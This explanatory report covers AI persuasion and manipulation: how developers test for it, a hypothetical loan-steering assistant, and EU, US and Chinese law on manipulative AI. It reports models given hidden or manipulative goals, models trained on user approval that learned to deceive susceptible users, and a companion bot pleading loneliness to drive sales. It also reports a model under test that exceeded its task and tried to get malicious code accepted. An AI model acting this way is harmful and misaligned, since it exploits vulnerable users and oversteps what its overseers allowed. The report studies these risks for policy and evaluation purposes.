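| Subject and outcome | Slanted cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
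| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: gave up a bonus for a trial supply | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The AI had its largest effects in finance, the only subject in which it also had a significant effect on what people did with money. The investment result is hard to interpret because people invested in their own final choice of funds. They may have followed the AI's advice, or the conversation may just have made them more confident.

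In health, the AI without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards, which may have been unusually convincing because they were written as reviews by other users. The model's safety training may also have made it stilted on medical subjects, since participants found it repetitive and less helpful there. A good result in one subject therefore doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

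An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The two versions of the model didn't differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, because the model may have tried fear on people who were already resisting.

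Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation, even though nearly twice as many people changed sides on financial questions after talking to it as after reading the cards. The company evidently does not consider a large experimental effect critical unless it could also lead to severe harm.

The study didn't test tailoring to individuals, so its results don't measure the danger of prediction. Akbulut and colleagues did not study highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, which they leave to future work. King lists deeply held beliefs, audio, video and AI agents among the subjects the company plans to study next.

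### What each kind of test can miss

Gausen distinguishes five ways to test a model for influence, from the cheapest to the most demanding.

**Refusal tests** check whether a model will agree to manipulate someone. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Several leading models could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. A refusal test works best when the request looks bad. An instruction to recommend a particular savings account looks harmless, and testing whether the model agrees to it doesn't show how hard the model will push.

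**Simulated users** are AI models that play the part of people, so developers can run thousands of conversations cheaply. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs different levels of expertise and resistance. When told to manipulate, the model used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to them, more than double the rate with real people. Tests with simulated users could also underestimate manipulation, because a simulated user that is more rational than most people, as many digital twins are, may never show the weakness that a model would exploit.

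The judge is another source of error. Google DeepMind's judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones. Human raters also disagreed about many of the difficult examples, so the low accuracy is partly because people have different ideas of what manipulation looks like.

**Expert probing**, or red teaming, can find failures that nobody thought to list. But an expert pretending to be lonely or in debt may not write like someone who is, so a model that singles out vulnerable users might not manipulate the expert.

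**Usage monitoring** examines real conversations after release. It can catch misuse that laboratory tests would miss, but people may already have been harmed by then. It also has no control group. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary published in December, lists reports of state-linked groups inventing identities to get hired as IT workers, extremists expanding their recruitment, and propagandists producing content in many languages. The institute notes that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

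**Randomised trials with people** can measure how a model affects them. The institute has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants over two years, including the contests between AI and expert persuaders. Trials can also produce unexpected results. In the institute's month-long study, people became most attached to a chatbot that made moderate efforts to build a relationship with them, not to the one that made the most effort. A developer who compared only a cold version and a very affectionate one would have missed this.

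Trials are slow, though, and their participants have agreed to take part. Researchers also can't ethically let a model ruin someone's finances to test whether it can. As Tadepalli argues, trial results may not carry over to everyday life. Linch thinks we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

All five methods depend on someone knowing where to look for manipulation, but it can also appear in tests of other abilities. In the summer of 2026, a model that the institute was testing on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

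### Five possible thresholds and one assistant

Suppose a company runs a budgeting assistant with two million users. A lender pays the company a commission, so the company instructs the assistant to recommend that lender's loans whenever a user is short of money, and doesn't tell users why. In a normal month, 5% of users take out a loan. A generic recommendation raises this to 7%, and one tailored to the user's chats raises it to 7.2%. All these figures are invented.

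| Possible threshold | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of prediction | Correct forecasts of who will borrow next month | 95.5%, compared with 95% for guessing that nobody will |
| Tailoring gain | Extra borrowing from tailored rather than generic recommendations | 0.2 points |
| Persuasive effect relative to experts | Rise in borrowing after a recommendation | 2.2 points, compared with 3 for human loan advisers |
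| Harm among the most susceptible | Rise among the 2% of users who recently missed a payment | 25 points |
| Covert aims | Whether users know about the commission | They don't |

A threshold of 90% accuracy would flag this assistant, but it would also flag a program that always guessed "no loan". If the threshold instead measured improvement over that program, the assistant would pass, because its predictions are barely better. Neither result is much evidence of how the company uses the forecasts, which would be just as accurate if it used them to warn people against borrowing. Developers can easily measure accuracy without exposing anyone to a sales pitch, and a sharp rise could be a reason to run other tests. But this company can find its most vulnerable users without sophisticated prediction, because it has records of their missed payments.

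The tailoring gain is also small. If the company deleted every personal detail, the generic recommendation would keep about 91% of the effect, so limiting access to personal data would help very little. The size of the gain is more useful for choosing a remedy than for detecting danger, because it indicates how much such limits could reduce the effect.

The assistant is less persuasive in each conversation than human loan advisers, so it looks safe by comparison, even though it talks to two million people, far more than any team of advisers could. Using human persuasiveness as the threshold has a different problem for leading models, which have already crossed it in some settings. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that their lead over coached debaters disappeared when they were held to human speed and message length. A developer could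 therefore make the same model pass or fail by changing how fast it was allowed to reply.

The fourth threshold catches the problem. The 2% of users who have missed payments number 40,000, and the recommendation leads to 10,000 extra loans among them, almost a quarter of all the extra loans. If borrowing in this group rises from 20% to 45%, a trial with just over 50 people in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The company could run the trial without recommending loans to anyone new, by randomly withholding the recommendation from people who would otherwise get it. The hard part is knowing which group to examine. The company would also have to decide what counts as harm, since a loan can save someone from a worse debt. Missed repayments six months later would be a better measure than the loan itself.

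A threshold for covert aims would flag the assistant before anyone borrowed. It would also flag the coding agent whose preferences came from a coin flip and the AI that misled physicians, neither of which relied on a profile. Testers could compare the assistant's advice with and without the commission, then ask users what they thought the assistant was trying to do.

But many hidden instructions are harmless, such as a request to keep answers short, so a workable rule would have to target aims that users would object to if they knew about them. Disclosure could also satisfy the rule without changing much, as in the book trial. If the budgeting company mentioned its commission in small print, its most indebted users would probably borrow as before, and only the fourth threshold would still flag the assistant. Aims that a model picks up in training are even harder to cover, because there is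 no written instruction to find.

Google DeepMind's critical level would probably not apply to the assistant at all, unless 10,000 bad loans count as harm at a severe scale.

### What training and design can change

Developers take a risk when they reward a model for user approval, because models trained this way have learned to manipulate the users who are susceptible. Gausen writes that emotional conversations with AI made people feel better immediately but had no lasting social or psychological benefit. A thumbs-up at the end of such a conversation would reward the model for that immediate effect.

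One alternative is to collect user ratings later. Users of the budgeting assistant might rate it highly on the day a loan arrives and quite differently when the third repayment is due. But later ratings are scarcer, are also affected by other events since then, and don't help with people who never realise the assistant steered them. Developers can also use a second model to filter out manipulative conversations during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried this with simulated users. It helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

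Developers can also write rules for behaviour. Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how its Claude models should act, says they should influence people through evidence and sound argument, not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This check is close to the threshold for covert aims, but the model has to apply it to itself.

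Rules of this kind can work. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information drastically reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories. But accuracy is a weaker safeguard when every option is defensible, as in the trial of the coding agent. Banning particular tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, might also do less than developers hope. Google DeepMind's correlations suggest that these appeals don't make a model more persuasive, so it could steer people just as well without them. In the view of Susser and his co-authors, a ban would still prevent a wrong.

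A third option is to let people see and edit what a system assumes about them. The nurse might open her profile and find "often tired", "worried about money" and "responds to discounts". She could delete the second entry or tell the company not to use any of the entries for offers. This would help people a model has misread, such as the women Llama took for men because they asked about technical subjects.

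Letting users view and correct their profiles would give only limited protection against steering. Corrections also make a profile more useful to a seller. The assistant could infer a deleted entry again from the user's next question about rent, and some of its guesses may exist only in the model's internal numbers, which a settings page would not list. Many of the strongest effects in recent trials also did not require a profile.

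The budgeting company could measure how much such a page protects people by offering it to a random half of its users. If those users took out as many loans as the rest, the company would have to change the assistant's instructions instead.

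## What the law prohibits

A budgeting assistant that secretly favours one lender in return for a commission would probably already be illegal in the European Union. A consumer law from 2005 forbids traders from hiding the commercial purpose of what they tell customers. An authority would have to show that hiding the commission was likely to affect the average customer's decision, but not that the assistant was good at predicting who would borrow.

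Each law below regulates the data a company uses, how it influences people and the harm that follows, what the most advanced models can do, or particular settings such as elections and shopping. None limits how accurately a system may predict people. The table shows whether each law applies to an AI that persuades strongly without a profile of the person, as the one that beat expert debaters did.

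| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Applies without a profile? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | Only in part |
| EU Digital Services Act, limits on targeted ads | In force for all platforms since February 2024 | No |
| EU AI Act, bans on manipulation and exploitation | Applied since February 2025, enforced since August 2026 | Yes, if the harm is significant |
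| EU AI Act, duties for the most advanced models | Enforced since August 2026 | Yes, for risks on a large scale |
| EU political advertising regulation | Applied since October 2025 | Labelling rules only |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Yes |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Yes, in part |
| California and New York laws on companion chatbots | In force | Yes, but they barely restrict selling |
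| New York law on personalised prices | In force | No |
| Chinese measures on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Yes |

### Limits on personal data

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, including to predict their interests or behaviour. That covers inferring people's traits and predicting their choices. Profiling is legal if the company has a valid ground for it, such as consent, but people can order a company to stop profiling them for direct marketing.

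The law is stricter about sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent or another narrow exception to use them. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice decided in case C-184/20 that this protection also covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data. A Lithuanian ethics commission had to publish officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the court treated publishing it as processing sensitive data.

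A 2023 ruling against Meta added that the protection applies even if the information revealed is wrong, so a company can't defend itself by pointing out that its model often misjudges people's religion.

But the list of sensitive data leaves out much of what a persuader would want to know, such as extraversion or the nurse's late shifts, money worries and weakness for discounts. Depression is on the list because it concerns health, but loneliness probably isn't unless the company treats it as a sign of illness.

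The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, and from showing any ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. Both bans apply even if the user consents. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public. This definition fits Facebook much better than a private conversation with a chatbot.

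Rules on data use are comparatively easy to enforce. A regulator has to show what data a company used and that the company had no right to use it that way, but doesn't have to show that an ad changed anyone's mind. The GDPR also makes the company responsible for showing that it complied.

The law restricts persuasion much less when it doesn't rely on a profile. A chatbot processes personal data whenever it reads a user's message, so the GDPR still applies, but packing an answer with factual claims isn't profiling. It is less clear whether a chatbot is profiling when it detects a user's fear of debt and chooses its next argument accordingly. That arguably evaluates the person, even if the chatbot retains nothing afterwards.

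The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that affect people significantly. In 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities said targeted ads usually don't count as such decisions, but might if the advertiser uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities. Their example was regularly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty, which is close to what the budgeting assistant does.

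### Manipulation that causes significant harm

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Point (a) concerns manipulation and point (b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerable people. An authority would have to establish the following elements:

| | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | A subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
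| Effect on behaviour | Material distortion: the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so they take one they wouldn't otherwise have taken | Material distortion of behaviour |
| Harm | Significant harm to someone, or a reasonable likelihood of it | The same |

Suppose a companion app charges €60 a month for its full version and also sells virtual gifts. Its developer has trained the assistant to increase sales, and it has learned to tell every user who tries to leave that it will be lonely without them. It has no profile of any user. A recently divorced man of 52 talks to it every night. He upgrades, and over eight months he spends €4,000 he had set aside for rent.

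An assistant that pretends to suffer in order to make a sale is probably using a deceptive technique. The ban may apply even if the developer never told it to do this, although the word "purposefully" seems to favor the developer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that point (a) applies even without an intention to manipulate. The ban could therefore cover the chatbots that learned to deceive susceptible users, if a company released one.

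The man's loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under point (b), even though it made him easier to influence. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can be lonely, though they add that exploiting it may still fall under point (a). His age might count if he were 80, and serious debt might count as a specific economic situation. The law firm Freshfields cites the guidelines' example of insurers that exploit poorer customers' situation by using AI to charge them more.

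Point (b) doesn't require a manipulative technique, so even a truthful offer could violate it. But the truthful meal-kit ad timed for the end of the nurse's shift would probably violate neither point, because it doesn't deceive her and ordinary tiredness is no more specific than loneliness.

To show distortion, the authority has to compare what people did with what they would have done otherwise. A randomised comparison can show this for a group. If 10% of users upgrade after the lonely plea and 4% after a plain offer, at least six in ten of the upgrades that followed the plea wouldn't have happened with the plain offer. Companies often run such comparisons to improve their sales, so the best evidence may already be in their files.

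The guidelines consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the people affected are. Losing €4,000 of rent money would probably qualify, especially if the man also withdrew from his friends. A single €60 payment probably wouldn't. The answer is less clear if 100,000 people each lose €60, because the total is €6 million and the guidelines treat scale as relevant, but no individual has lost much.

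The harm must also result from the distorted decision. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission says that AI-assisted scams may fall under the two bans if the financial harm is significant and has a plausible causal link to the AI, for example through a deepfake of a relative. The man's payment records and chat logs might be enough to establish this link if they show that the purchases followed the pleas.

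Point (a) can therefore apply to strong steering that does not use a profile. If a hospital used the AI that misled physicians, the case would be easier to make than the divorced man's, because harm to another person, such as a patient, counts. The case against the coding agent that pushed analysts towards options chosen by coin flip would be weak, since both options were defensible. If a shopping agent buys the sponsored meal kit without asking the nurse, it is hard to identify a decision of hers that the agent distorted.

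### Who enforces the bans

Violating Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office handles assistants offered by the company that built the underlying model, and AI built into very large platforms and search engines, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities handle most other systems. If the companion app runs on another company's model, the divorced man's complaint goes to a national authority.

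EU countries had until August 2025 to appoint a national contact point, but in March 2026 the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

In its May report, the Commission acknowledged that nobody yet had practical experience with the bans. Most member states saw no reason to change the list, and the Commission said the worst AI companions, addictive designs and "dark patterns" (interfaces that trick or pressure people) might already fall under it. Amendments in July 2026 added new prohibitions to Article 5, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The Commission had identified a gap for AI that produces sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. Points (a) and (b) don't cover such systems because they don't manipulate their victims into doing anything.

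### Duties for the most advanced models

The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. It lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A model could therefore qualify without targeting individuals, for example by persuading millions of people with the same facts. Companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached, and then test the model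 against them.

OpenAI signed the code, although it had removed persuasion from its own framework three months earlier. Google and Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

A regulator could act without finding a victim if a developer failed to test for manipulation, tested badly or ignored the results. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand access to a model, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. But the companies choose their own risk levels, and the code doesn't specify how many points of attitude change are too many. It also does little for one lonely customer, because it is about large populations and powerful people.

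### Elections

Under the EU's regulation on political advertising, an advertiser can use personal data to target online political ads only if it collected the data directly from the person and that person explicitly agreed to their use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling with sensitive data even with consent. The same limits apply when a platform itself optimises who sees an ad, which was the hidden influence in several of the Facebook studies.

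A campaign that sends everyone the same message avoids these limits and only has to label it and say who paid. The limits therefore don't cover most of what made AI persuasive in political experiments, which didn't depend on personal data. A label might still help, since people who knew that a chatbot intended to persuade them changed their views less. The definition of political advertising includes messages a party produces itself, so a European party that ran its own persuasive chatbot would probably have to label it.

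Google and Meta responded by ceasing to sell political ads in the EU in autumn 2025, calling the rules unworkable or legally uncertain. This ended both targeted and untargeted political ads on their services. Smaller parties may have lost more than large ones, which have other ways to reach voters.

### Shopping

The 2005 consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, covers misleading and aggressive selling with or without AI and doesn't require significant harm. An authority has to show that a practice was likely to lead people to make a commercial decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. In the *Compass Banca* case of 2024, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

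The directive may help the divorced man more than the AI Act does. It counts exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement as a sign of aggressive selling, but only if the trader knows about the misfortune. A company whose assistant keeps no profile might say it didn't know about his divorce, though that would be less convincing if the company advertised the app to lonely people.

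On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It isn't law yet, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the main articles:

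- **Article 10** would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the company's business. It comes with a blacklist of designs that are always illegal.
- **Article 12** would extend the Digital Services Act's two bans on targeted ads beyond online platforms. That should bring in ads inside chatbots.
- **Article 13** would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

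In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain one. Article 10 applies without a profile or proof of significant harm, so it looks like the better tool against the chatbot's lonely plea, but a court would first have to decide whether what a chatbot says is part of its "interface".

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that companies would mostly only have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models. Someone whose only nightly conversation is with an AI, and who dreads losing it, seems unlikely to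 turn the features off.

The proposal also has rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf, an area where Article 5 of the AI Act is weakest. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether these rules would protect anyone.

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Both also require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and Californians harmed by a violation can sue. A missing notice is easy to prove. But neither law would stop the chatbot from begging the divorced man to upgrade, and a notice wouldn't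 help him because he already knows he is talking to an AI.

A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. A prosecutor would have to prove that intention, which is difficult when a model learned the behaviour by itself.

New York also requires sellers who personalise prices using customers' personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law doesn't forbid personalised prices. A federal judge dismissed a challenge to it by retailers in October 2025.

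### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates the relationship between people and chatbots more directly. Its measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, adopted in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. Five government agencies issued them, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The draft measures defined such services as AI that communicates and thinks in human-like ways and engages in "emotional interaction with humans". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that this definition could cover only companion apps or nearly every chatbot.

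The December 2025 draft would have banned using emotional traps to push people into unreasonable decisions, and would have forbidden providers to make psychological control or addiction a design goal. It would also have required providers to get separate consent before training models on users' conversations. This requirement was aimed at models that learn from users' reactions without needing profiles of them.

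Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that the final measures require providers to assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The authorities therefore don't have to wait for a complaint. They also have wide discretion, and the measures aim to safeguard national security too, so a company may find it hard to tell in advance which emotional appeals are acceptable.

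### Are the rules too vague?

Technology companies complain that they can't tell what European law would require of them. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), Kasper Peters's statement for the industry association CCIA Europe, mainly objects that the proposed act overlaps with existing rules and would have several authorities policing similar practices. The association also calls the new definition of vulnerable consumers vague. That definition would include people in a situation serious enough to impair their judgement, which the association takes to cover addiction and financial distress. To foresee such situations, companies might have to watch their users more closely and collect data that they are supposed to avoid collecting under the GDPR. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) made a similar objection before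 the proposal appeared.

The proposal partly addresses the reasonable worry about surveillance. Articles 12 and 13 state that traders don't have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. Since 2005, the directive has also required traders to consider what they could reasonably foresee. The companion app's provider wouldn't need to monitor anyone to foresee that many of its users are lonely.

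Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the same definition protects too few people. Exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch, often temporarily, and the definition's gravity requirement could exclude most of these cases. The two sides' different readings of the same phrase are some evidence that it is vague.

Campaigners and companies might both prefer clear prohibitions. Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the blacklist, arguing that making regulators prove unfairness case by case has done little to stop dark patterns. But the association warns that a ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could also block reminders to turn on two-factor authentication. An exception for security warnings would allow those reminders.

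A blacklist is less suited to conversation. Legislators can precisely describe a fake countdown or a hidden cancel button, but they can't list every misleading combination of true statements. The chatbots that talked down unsponsored books didn't need any trick that would look bad on its own. For conversations, regulators will probably have to use a general standard. They could make it more predictable by saying what evidence they will accept, such as the comparison between the lonely plea and the plain offer, which a company could run before launch.

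### Do they block useful personalisation?

Most of these laws allow ordinary personalisation. The Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and they treat recommendations that people understand and can control as lawful. An assistant that learns the nurse's allergies and recommends suitable meals does not breach Article 5, though the GDPR would require her explicit consent to use the allergy data.

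The bans on ads based on sensitive data also block ads that some people may want. Someone trying to quit smoking might be happy for a platform to use their health data to show them ads for nicotine patches. The Digital Services Act forbids this even if they ask for it, and Article 12 would extend the ban to other services. A chatbot could still mention patches when the user brings up smoking, because answering the current question doesn't require a profile. Legislators could also allow such ads at a user's explicit request, though after years of cookie banners, it is doubtful how freely people would choose.
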